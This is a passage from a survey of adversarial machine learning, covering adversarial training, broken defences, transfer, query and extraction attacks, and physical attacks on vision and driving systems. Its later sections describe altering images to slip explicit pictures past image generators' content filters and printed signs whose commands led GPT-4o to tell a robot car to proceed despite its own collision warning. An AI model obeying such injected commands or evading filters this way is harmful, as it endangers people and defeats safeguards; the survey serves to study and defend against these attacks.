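Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images altered by a seven-step attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. Each attack step needs its own gradient calculation, so this took about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1 percent against the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, to 50.0 percent against seven steps of projected gradient descent, and to 45.8 percent against twenty. Testing only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten points.

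The success of adversarial training depended on the size of the network and the strength of the training attack. Small networks trained this way assigned every image to the same class. Networks trained only on one-step examples at a large budget learned to recognise that narrow set of images and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of changes used in training. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a network trained for a budget of 0.3 kept 89.3 percent accuracy under the strongest attack, but its accuracy fell sharply once the attack budget slightly exceeded 0.3.

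### Why published defences failed

Many researchers looked for defences that were less demanding than adversarial training. Often, the resulting model still had adversarial examples, but attackers could no longer use the gradient to find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading conference. Their developers claimed that all nine resisted white-box attacks, but seven relied on this effect.

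Suppose the hospital cleans every scan with a noise filter before classifying it, and the filter rounds values in a way that prevents the attacker from computing a usable gradient through it. The filter's output looks much like its input, since otherwise it would ruin the scans. The attacker can therefore run the real filter when computing the label, but treat it as changing nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example.

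Other defences made random changes to each image, such as resizing it, so that the gradient differed every time. The attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Others passed the image through such a long calculation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit, and the attackers rewrote the search in terms of other variables to avoid this. The attacks cut the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0 and 9 percent, and that of the remaining one, for handwritten digits, to 55 percent. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which was among the nine, kept an accuracy of 47 percent, in line with their claim.

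Some signs of a spoiled gradient are easy to check. A multi-step attack should beat a single-step attack, and a white-box attack should beat a black-box attack. An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation should always succeed, because the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. If results against a defence appear to break any of these rules, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons.

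By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests by adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To see whether better testing had produced better defences, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Most of the defended models were no more accurate under attack than comparable undefended models. The attacks required no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. The researchers offered their code and examples to the inventors of the defences. One group did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

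One frequent mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Another was to maximise the wrong quantity. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If an altered picture of a cat scores 0.40 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.30 for fox, the loss is 0.92, but the attack has failed because the model still chooses cat. If the picture scores 0.45 for cat and 0.55 for dog, the attack has succeeded, but the loss is only 0.80. A perfect search for the highest loss would therefore choose the failed attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that many tests had used a loss function with this kind of flaw.

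Some defences try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. Tramèr and colleagues attacked many of these by choosing an ordinary image from another class and altering the attacked image until both produced similar values in an inner layer of the network. This left the detector little basis for telling them apart. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless to an attacker. Black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs, can sometimes succeed against such a model when gradient-based attacks fail.

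Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one has to be tailored to its defence. They claim only that the tests had not shown the thirteen defences to work, not that the ideas behind them are worthless. A defender who claims robustness has to be right about every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that succeeds.

### Standard tests and current scores

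Adaptive attacks take expert labour, so researchers also wanted a fixed test that anyone could run. AutoAttack combines four attacks and has no settings for the user to choose. As *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes, its components include Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, and two versions of projected gradient descent. The public ranking RobustBench applies AutoAttack to published models under the same budgets. In an early edition from late 2020, two defences from peer-reviewed conferences scored below 1 percent, and k-Winners-Take-All scored 18.5 percent.

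Designers can tune a defence to pass a fixed test, so *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. The ranking also restricts which kinds of model may enter, because AutoAttack can give misleading results on some designs. A score is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower it, whereas a certificate gives a lower limit.

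*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with undefended ones in July 2026. The newest of these models date from 2024. The table shows its results beside the older figures. The attack budget is 8 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

| Model | Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, RobustBench in 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
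| Network of Mądry and colleagues, RobustBench in 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Leading entry, RobustBench in 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Most robust model, Bunzel in 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Average of 30 defended models, Bunzel in 2026 | ImageNet | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Attacks that change images by an amount people can hardly see still make the best CIFAR-10 model misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise gets right. CIFAR-10 consists of small images in ten classes. The average ImageNet model does worse against changes half as large, and it misclassifies more than a quarter of the images even without an attack.

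Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on defences rarely report how accurate an undefended model would have been. The best undefended models reach 99.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 91.0 percent on ImageNet. Much of their lead over defended models comes from better network designs, so he also compared defended and undefended models of the same design. The defended ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. If the hospital's classifier lost as much accuracy as the ImageNet models, it would misclassify about 85 more of every 1,000 ordinary scans, even without an attack. Adversarial training can also affect how much a model reveals about its training data, which other experiments measure.

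### Attacks through a surrogate model

An attacker without access to the target's gradients has to compute them on a surrogate model instead. Mądry and colleagues measured how much this weakens the attack. A seven-step attack computed on their CIFAR-10 network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0 percent, while the same attack computed on a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2 percent. Images computed on a surrogate trained in the ordinary way had almost no effect, and accuracy stayed at 86.0 percent.

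In most transfer experiments, the surrogate and the target learn from the same data. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, noticed how unrealistic this was when they tried to test the commercial services of large technology companies. They did not know the companies' training data, the number of examples in each class, or the network design. They then built an experiment that varied all three. It used three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, with one set of pictures from Google's image search and another from Bing's. They trained three network designs on each set with four different balances between the classes and ran about 13,000 tests.

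Attacks were much weaker when the surrogate differed from the target in the source of its images, its design or its class balance. Class balance could matter in the hospital, where urgent scans are much rarer than routine ones and an intruder may not know the proportion. An intruder who knows that the hospital uses a published model avoids these problems. Simple image distortions, which need no surrogate, were also an effective alternative.

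### Query attacks

If the target returns its probabilities, the attacker can measure the gradient instead of borrowing one. The simplest way is to raise one pixel value by a small amount h and see how the loss changes:

slope for value i ≈ [L(x with value i raised by h, y) − L(x, y)] / h.

Computing a gradient this way takes one query for each value in the image and one for the unchanged image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so each gradient takes 3,073 queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels requires 150,529 queries per gradient, so an attack of twenty steps would need about 3 million.

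Practical attacks save queries by changing all the pixels at once in random directions and estimating a rough gradient from the answers. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used this approach to make an ImageNet classifier give labels they chose. They typically needed about 11,500 queries per image when the classifier returned all its probabilities, and about 2.7 million when it returned only the top label. At 1,000 queries a day, the first attack would take about 12 days and the second more than seven years. An operator can therefore greatly slow query attacks by limiting each account's queries and hiding probabilities, and can log queries to look for suspicious patterns. These limits don't stop a transfer attack, which may need to send the target only one image.

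### Copying the model

An attacker willing to make many queries can use them to copy the target model, which is called model extraction. Ordinary pictures are inefficient for this because a typical photograph of a cat lies far from any boundary between classes, so the attacker learns little from the label "cat". Pictures close to a boundary are more useful because their labels help locate it. For example, suppose a model gives one label to inputs below an unknown threshold between 0 and 1 and another label to inputs above it. An attacker who always queries the middle of the remaining interval knows the threshold to within a thousandth after ten queries, while ten random queries would usually leave an interval many times wider.

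Real models have decision boundaries in thousands of dimensions, but adversarial examples provide inputs near them. In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) made adversarial examples on a local model, sent them to commercial image-recognition services from companies including Microsoft, IBM and Google, and trained the local model further on the answers. Because the local model had already learned to process images, they needed far fewer queries than training a copy from scratch would have required.

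The attacker can read the copy's parameters and so regains white-box access, but only to the copy. They can run thousands of steps of projected gradient descent on it without querying the service again. Using the result on the real service is still a transfer attack and may fail, but the copy was trained on the target's own outputs, which removes some of the mismatch that concerned Alecci and colleagues.

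### Does openness help the attacker?

If attackers do better with a surrogate that resembles the target, a defender might prefer to say nothing about the model. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied the value of hiding whether the target has a defence. They ran nine transfer attacks with 181 models, about half of them defended models from RobustBench and the rest undefended. The table shows the average share of images that the targets misclassified. The defended surrogate has middling robustness.

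| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| Defended, CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| Undefended, ImageNet | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| Defended, ImageNet | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

Attacks work best when the surrogate and the target are either both defended or both undefended. Earlier studies had nearly always used undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack with a defended surrogate made defended targets misclassify 29.5 percent of the images, compared with 16.9 percent for the strongest attack with an undefended one. The surrogate's level of robustness made little difference.

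Fenaux and colleagues used a game-theoretic model to measure how much a defender gains by hiding whether a model has a defence. In one attack on ImageNet, if the defender discloses the defence, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.4 percent. If the defender keeps the choice secret and randomly uses an undefended model about 22 percent of the time, the attacker cannot be sure of matching the defender's choice, and the error rate falls to 36.1 percent. Disclosure raised the error rate in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure raised it by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

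These amounts are tiny compared with the benefit of having a defence, so the study gives an organisation little reason to hide that it defends its model. The study does not test releasing the parameters, which would help an attacker far more. Bunzel's 98 defended CIFAR-10 models misclassify an average of 46.6 percent of the images under white-box attack, compared with 29.5 percent under the best transfer attack on a largely similar collection. Releasing the details of a defence gives away more than revealing that it exists but less than releasing the parameters, and Tramèr and colleagues' work suggests that an adaptive attacker would want exactly those details.

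### Medical images and the motive for fraud

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) examined why anyone would attack a medical classifier, a question of motive that experiments on photographs of cats and dogs leave open. They built three classifiers of a kind then common in medical research, one to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and one for melanoma in close-up pictures of skin. They attacked each classifier with projected gradient descent, using changes too small for people to see, and with a visible patch. They tried both methods as white-box attacks and as transfer attacks from a separately trained surrogate.

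All three classifiers were accurate on unaltered images, but the white-box attack with invisible changes reduced their accuracy to zero. The transfer attacks also made the classifiers mislabel most images. Medical images were thus no harder to attack than the everyday photographs in earlier experiments, despite being far more uniform.

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues consider attackers inside the health system who stand to gain money. Many American doctors receive a fee for each procedure, and insurers want evidence that a procedure is necessary. If an insurer used software to check skin images before paying for an operation, a dishonest dermatologist could alter pictures of harmless moles so that the software reported melanoma. The paper adds that doctors and hospitals already consider what insurers will pay when they choose billing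 codes, so fraud by adversarial example would extend an existing habit.

The scenario partly answers Gilmer and colleagues' objection to small changes. The dermatologist takes the picture and sends the file, so they control every pixel without breaking into anything. They also have a reason to keep the change subtle, because an auditor may later compare the image with the patient's skin. But the dermatologist could instead send a photograph of somebody else's melanoma, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The adversarial example is the better choice only if the insurer can catch substitutions, for instance by looking for the same picture in two claims. Finlayson and colleagues offered the scenario as a warning about incentives and did not claim that anyone had committed this fraud.

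Some doctors and patients now show medical images to general-purpose models, and researchers have begun to attack these models too. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) altered chest X-rays from a collection of COVID-19 cases and caused OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to misdiagnose them confidently. It says an attacker could insert the changes through compromised scanners, storage systems or hospital networks. *When Background Matters* (2026) reports attacks that misdirected the diagnoses of several models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on skin images, mammograms, and brain and body scans. These individual examples show that the models can fail, but not how often an attacker would succeed in a clinic, where a doctor may also read the scan.

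### Current vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions in words about a picture. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked commercial models of this kind without access to their parameters. Their surrogates were public versions of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. The attacker takes a source picture, which people will see, and a target picture, which the model should believe it sees. Projected gradient descent then looks for the change that makes the surrogates' numbers for the source as similar as possible to those for the target:

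maximise the sum over surrogates f of similarity(f(x + δ), f(target)), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The search ran for 15,000 steps, and random alterations to the picture along the way made the result less dependent on the particular surrogates.

The most dangerous example altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that causes severe birth defects, so that models would mistake it for Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick were each asked five times whether the product was safe during pregnancy, and they said yes every time. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine and gave a warning. The attack needed a budget of 32 brightness levels, four times the usual one, because the models could otherwise read the name on the box. All 25 wrong answers also came from a single picture, so they are weak evidence about medicine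 boxes in general.

The larger tests mostly used the usual budget of 8. Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news" and asked six models whether the pictures were authentic. The share of answers that called the event fake ranged from 37.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100 percent for a Gemini model. They also altered portraits of ten celebrities, trying to make models mistake each person for each of the other nine. Four models failed to name the real person in 84 to 96 percent of cases but named the intended person in 22 to 54 percent, which fits the general finding that targeted attacks are harder.

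Zhang and colleagues asked three image generators to make cartoon versions of ten explicit pictures, and the generators' content filters blocked all ten. After the researchers altered the pictures to resemble dolls or teddy bears, the filters let through between 70 and 100 percent of them, depending on the generator and the toy.

Better training in honesty or caution would not stop these attacks, since the models answer honestly about what they perceive. Szegedy and colleagues found the weakness in AlexNet in 2013, and in the spring of 2026 leading commercial models were still vulnerable to a method about a decade old. Zhang and colleagues regard their success rates as a minimum, because a real attacker could try many pictures in private and publish only those that worked. However, they chose the source and target pictures by hand, so the rates do not apply to arbitrary pairs.

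They also reply to the objection that attackers do not need to be subtle. Someone who asks a model about a picture can see the picture too, and would notice a crude substitution. The attacker must still get the altered file in front of the victim, for example in a social media post or an online shop, so a pregnant woman who photographs the box herself is safe from this attack.

### The attacker's hold on the file

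Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model, while readers expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt. For digital adversarial examples, the most favourable condition is control of the exact pixels. The dishonest dermatologist has this control, as does anyone who posts a picture online if the service does not alter the file too much, but an intruder at the hospital must first gain write access.

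A driver trying to fool a roadside camera can alter the license plate but not the digital image itself. A change of 8 brightness levels, calculated for one exact image, may be hidden by the effects of distance, light and motion. The driver can make much larger changes to the plate, but each has to work in every picture the camera might take.

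## Physical trials with signs, stickers and light

If x + δ is an altered surface, such as a painted number plate, the classifier receives t(x + δ), where t stands for everything that happens between the surface and the array of numbers the classifier reads. The attacker does not know t in advance, and t changes with every frame.

Distance alone can erase a fine pattern. A sign that is 60 pixels wide in a picture taken at 10 metres is about 15 pixels wide at 40 metres, so each pixel in the farther picture averages a 4-by-4 block from the closer one. If the attacker's pattern alternates between slightly brighter and slightly darker dots, that average is close to the original colour. Printing also adds errors. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) found that even the best commercial colour 3D printers reproduced colours inaccurately, and that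 the error varied from print to print.

The first physical trial avoided most of these difficulties. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed pictures they had altered with the fast gradient sign method, photographed the pages with a phone, and found that the pictures could still fool a classifier. However, QR codes on the page let software straighten, crop and resize each photograph before classification. The trial therefore tested the effects of camera noise, lighting and rescaling, but not of viewing angle or camera movement.

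### Optimising over expected transformations

Athalye and colleagues put the unknown t into the search itself. The attacker chooses a probability distribution T over the viewing conditions they expect, and then looks for the δ that maximises

average over t from T of [ log P(y* | t(x + δ)) − λ × distance(t(x + δ), t(x)) ].

P(y* | ·) is the probability the model gives the attacker's chosen label y*, and λ sets how heavily visible changes are penalised. The distance is measured between colours, on a scale where equal steps look about equally large to people. The method is called expectation over transformation.

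Suppose there are only three viewing conditions: front, left and right. One pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.98 from the front and 0.02 from each side, so its average log probability is −2.6. Another gives 0.6 from all three directions, for an average of −0.5. The search ranks the second pattern higher, although the first is far better from the front.

At each step the computer samples a new batch of random conditions, computes the gradient through each one and moves δ in the average direction, as in the attacks on randomised defences. For a solid object, δ changes the surface colours of a 3D model, and t renders the model from a random direction. Once the direction is fixed, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. The method handles uncertainty about the view, but Athalye and colleagues still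 needed white-box access to the classifier, a standard ImageNet network. The driver with the painted plate would also need to find a surrogate for the classifier.

In simulation, a classifier was shown 1,000 altered photographs, each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scale, position, brightness and noise. It gave the attacker's label 96.4 percent of the time on average. The average was 83.4 percent for 200 altered surfaces on ten kinds of object, seen from any side, though a few of these surfaces fooled the classifier much less often.

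The researchers then added lighting changes and colour errors of up to 30 percent to the simulated conditions, 3D-printed two objects, and photographed each 100 times while walking around it. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. It had correctly identified the unaltered prints every time. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the work as perhaps the first in which altering the surface of a complex 3D object fooled a classifier from different angles.

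A wider range of viewing conditions requires a more visible change, and the method is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range. The simulated camera distance for the turtle varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, whereas the distance between a car and a road sign may shrink tenfold as the car approaches.

### Glasses, stickers and the moving camera

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed eyeglass frames with a pattern that made a face-recognition system identify the wearer as another person of their choosing. As Athalye and colleagues recount, the attacker collected a set of photographs, then searched for one pattern that worked across all of them. To deal with printing errors, the search accounted for the colours the printer could reproduce. The portraits were all taken head-on, which made the view easier to predict, but the trial did not show whether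 the attack works when the wearer turns away. The glasses suit an attacker who must get past a guard, because a person can wear a conspicuous pair without seeming to hide their face.

Road signs are harder to attack because the camera moves toward them. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues published "NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles". They argued that images altered by the standard methods stop working when the viewpoint changes. A moving car photographs a sign from many distances and angles, so by their argument it should read most of the frames correctly.

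Two replies appeared in the same month, expectation over transformation and *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* by Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues. The second became known for its stickers on stop signs and was published at a conference in 2018. Evtimov and colleagues photographed the real object many times by hand and optimised one change over the whole set, using the photographs to supply the variation in viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues, who had a competing method, objected that this took a lot of photography for each attack and worked only on flat objects. They also described the physical evidence from such work as a few data points on nonstandard classifiers.

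Both replies show that Lu and colleagues' result depended on the attack method. An attack designed for a moving camera can do much better than one optimised for a single picture. But detecting a sign is harder than classifying a picture of one, because the detector must also find the sign in a whole street scene. Chen and colleagues addressed this part of the objection with ShapeShifter, an attack that applied expectation over transformation to a detector. According to a survey by Gupta and Passerone (2026), *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, the detector consistently mistook the altered stop signs for other objects under physical conditions.

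The number of frames still matters. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers the last 50 metres before a sign in 3.6 seconds, and a camera taking 30 frames a second records 108 frames in that time. If the model reads one frame in ten correctly, as it did with the baseball, the car gets about 11 correct readings. Software that stops the car after any three correct readings would stop it, but software that takes a majority vote would not. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the correct readings may also come together, and they are of little use if they all come in the last few metres.

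### Written commands

Some experimental robots and driving systems use a vision-language model, which can read text, to decide what to do. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) exploited this ability in *CHAI* with signs that carry commands in plain language. A "Proceed" sign worked in some colours and failed in others, so they searched for the best combination of words and colours.

A language model first built a small dictionary of promising phrases by proposing short commands, testing them on the target and using the results to propose better ones. A second search then drew random combinations of phrase, letter colour and, for some tasks, background colour. It kept the combinations that worked on the most pictures and drew the next batch closer to them. This search needed only black-box access to the target's answers, but the attacker also knew the task and the operator's standing instructions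 to the model.

Burbano and colleagues designed one sign to work on many pictures of landing sites, for the same reason that Athalye and colleagues averaged over views. This shared sign succeeded on 71 percent of new pictures. Signs designed for individual pictures succeeded on 84 percent of those pictures but only 48 percent of new ones.

The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Success means that the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

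| Task | Pictures | Sign | Success without sign | Success with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | Simulator | Added digitally | 0% | 68.1% |
| Choosing a driving action | Photographs of real streets | Added digitally | 6.2% | 81.8% |
| Finding a police car from a drone | Simulator | Added digitally | 0% | 95.5% |
| Driving a small robotic car, sign on the obstacle | The robot's own camera | Printed | 4.3% | 87.8% |
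| Driving a small robotic car, sign beside the obstacle | The robot's own camera | Printed | 4.3% | 92.5% |

The first three success rates come from the paper's original version. A revised version gives 72.75 percent for landing and 92.0 percent for finding the police car. In a separate test, a simulated drone flew the same route repeatedly. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to a debris-covered roof in 92 percent of runs.

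Only the trials with the robotic car used a printed sign and a real camera. A second robot blocked the car's way, so the correct command was to stop. Burbano and colleagues varied the lighting and the positions of the robots and the sign, and counted how often the model told the car to proceed in the resulting photographs. The percentages are therefore rates of wrong commands, not collisions. The headline of The Decoder's article *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* claims more than these trials showed, because none of them used a full-sized self-driving car.

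The results also depended on the model. With InternVL, an open model, the printed signs succeeded in 54 percent of cases when placed on the obstacle and 42 percent when placed beside it. Even without a sign, the model wrongly chose to proceed in 17 percent of cases. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to attack on new pictures because it was better at reading.

The choice of words affected the success rate more than the choice of colours. On the landing task, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours succeeded 6 percent of the time, a phrase from the dictionary in plain colours 26 percent, and the best combination 73 percent. An ordinary adversarial patch, tested on a different model, did worse than the best combination, succeeding 10 percent of the time when it covered 5.5 percent of the picture and 40 percent when it covered 64 percent.

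### Is a readable command an adversarial example?

If someone holds up a sign saying "Turn left" while people are crossing the road, the correct action is still to brake. The sign can be considered an adversarial example because it doesn't change the true meaning of the scene. In the robot trial, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by an instruction to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

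The counterargument is that signs are supposed to influence drivers. If a road worker holds up a sign saying "Proceed" beside a closed lane, the correct action changes. The model has to decide whether the person holding the sign has the authority to give that command and whether the command makes sense in the circumstances. This makes the attack a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into material that a language model reads. Burbano and colleagues deceived the tracking system with the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car, which might also mislead a human observer in a helicopter.

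The case for calling these signs adversarial examples is strongest when the right action does not depend on the sign, as when pedestrians are in the way. The effect of colour also supports the case. If a model acts on "Proceed" in one colour but not in another, changing the colour alters the decision without altering the sign's meaning, which fits the standard definition.

Adversarial training against faint pixel changes does not teach a model whose written commands to obey. Removing all text from the picture would block the attack, but it would also stop the car from reading legitimate warnings. Burbano and colleagues point out that requiring signs to prove who issued them might work in a household with known members but not on a public street. They conclude that a robot must judge whether an instruction fits its surroundings and task.

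### Stripes and stereo cameras

A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing pictures from two lenses side by side. It finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far the point has shifted between them. The distance is

Z = f × B / d,

where B is the gap between the lenses, f is the focal length in pixels and d is the shift in pixels. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) used a gap of 0.3 metres, which it describes as common in self-driving cars. With f = 1,000, the back of a van 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels.

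If the van has vertical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software can match a stripe with its neighbour. A shift of 40 pixels then fits as well as the true shift of 30 and puts the van at 7.5 metres, while a shift of 20 puts it at 15 metres. An attacker can cause this error without knowing anything about neural networks.

Researchers at the University of Florida and two universities in Japan projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). A self-driving vehicle's perception system judged part of that surface to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They worked in simulation and with a real vehicle at a closed test site.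 The announcement, published in September, gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how reliably an attacker could cause the failure.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, notes that ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error, so the pattern is a safety problem even without an attack. This also suggests a remedy that does not depend on recognising an attacker's particular design. The team changed the conventional software to detect repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to these patterns.

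Earlier work shows why a pattern still needs physical testing. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that textures repeated without gaps misled stereo systems in digital tests but performed poorly as real patches. Regular gaps between the textures made the patches much more effective, including against a commercial depth camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tried to hide an obstacle rather than create a false one, as the Florida team did. In its simulation, a human figure covered in a computed texture blended into the background of the depth map, so a car that relied on the map might not brake.

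### Light that leaves no mark

Unlike a sticker, which stays on the sign for anyone to find, light can disappear as soon as the attack ends. Gupta and Passerone describe several attacks that use light. Hsiao and colleagues reflected sunlight from a round mirror onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80. Guo and colleagues used LEDs whose flicker people could not notice. The flicker produced stripes in the camera's picture because many cameras record an image row by row. Tsuruoka and colleagues made reflective patches that change a sign's appearance only when headlights shine on them at night.

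Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, aimed pulsed light at the camera itself. Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them so that both bright and dark areas show detail. The merging software relies on the lighting staying constant throughout. One design they cite has exposures of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. A lamp flashing 120 times a second gives about six flashes during the longest exposure but often none during the shortest. The exposures give inconsistent measures of the scene's brightness, and the merged picture may come out too dark or too bright. The attacker does not need to know how the software works or to synchronise the lamp exactly with the camera.

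Domeke and colleagues compared the pulses with steady light and random flashing to separate this effect from ordinary dazzle. The result was clearest with a Wyze security camera, whose picture had a median brightness of 11 on an 8-bit scale with no lamp, 68 under steady light and 82 under random flashing, but only 9 under the timed pulses. The pulses also made the camera switch on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials, which steady light and random flashing never did. Pictures from other cameras became brighter, and an iPhone alternated between bright and very dark frames.

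One camera that did not merge exposures also lost at least half its brightness in 27 to 30 percent of frames, though it rarely lost more than 80 percent. Some of the harm therefore comes from flashing light in general rather than from merging exposures.

They also tested a comma 3X, a camera device that runs OpenPilot driver-assistance software, in a parked car with the lamp 3 metres directly in front. In 23 percent of frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under the pulses it showed neither. They did not examine the software's internal decisions, so the test does not show that OpenPilot failed to detect anything.

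A moving car would be a much harder target. In simulation, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres, which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in 0.7 seconds, and in daylight it stayed below about 8 percent even at close range. A parked car or a fixed security camera gives the attacker more time.

Domeke and colleagues also tested a filter that discards exposures with abnormal brightness. It detected the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes and cut the typical brightness error from 60 to 13 percent. However, they corrupted only the longest exposure. The filter also took 109 milliseconds per picture, too slow for a camera that takes 30 frames a second, which allows 33 milliseconds for each.

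### From a chosen model to a vehicle on sale

The table sets out what each trial assumed about the attacker and the defender.

| Trial | What the attacker wants | What the attacker knows | What the attacker changes | How the input reaches the model | Defender's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed glasses | To be identified as someone else | Enough to compute the model's loss | The frames | Head-on portraits | None |
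| Stickers on signs | A wrong label | Enough to optimise over photographs | Part of the sign | Photographs from several positions | None |
| Printed turtle | The label "rifle" | All parameters | The colours of the surface | Photographs from many sides | None |
| Written commands | A chosen action | The task, its instructions and the model's answers | The words and colours of a sign | Simulated scenes, edited photographs or a robot's camera | None |
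| Stripes | A wrong distance | That the system uses stereo cameras | A pattern on part of the scene | Two cameras | Software that handles repeated patterns |
| Pulsed light | A spoiled picture | That the camera merges exposures | The light entering the lens | The camera's own processing | A filter, tested only in simulation |

In most of these trials, the researchers chose the model and tested it without defences. A manufacturer may use a different network trained on its own driving data, and an attack designed on a surrogate model is usually less effective against such a network. Burbano and colleagues tested general-purpose models as supplied and left models trained for driving to later work. They doubt that training for driving would remove the weakness on its own.

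A car may also combine its cameras with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Domeke and colleagues expect these sensors to help when a camera misses a pedestrian or another obstacle. The sensors are less useful for a stop sign because they may not be able to read its text. The car may also keep using a corrupted camera image if nothing reports a fault. A digital map could compensate if the camera misreads a stop sign, but not if the sign is temporary and missing from the map.

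It remains uncertain what the car does after a wrong output. One false distance might cause a sudden stop, or the software might discard it because it conflicts with the next ten frames. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* went further than most trials by testing a patterned vehicle with Baidu's open-source Apollo driving software, which includes the steps from perception to control, but the result applies only to Apollo as the researchers configured it. For the parked car with OpenPilot, finding out whether a blank screen meant a missed obstacle would have required driving the car towards something soft with the lamp flashing.

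## Tests on products in use

In a product test, researchers test a car, phone or email service in the form customers get it. The manufacturer chooses the model, training data and surrounding software, and usually keeps them secret. The researchers can observe the whole product, so they can measure system-level success directly, but they often cannot tell why an attack worked or failed.

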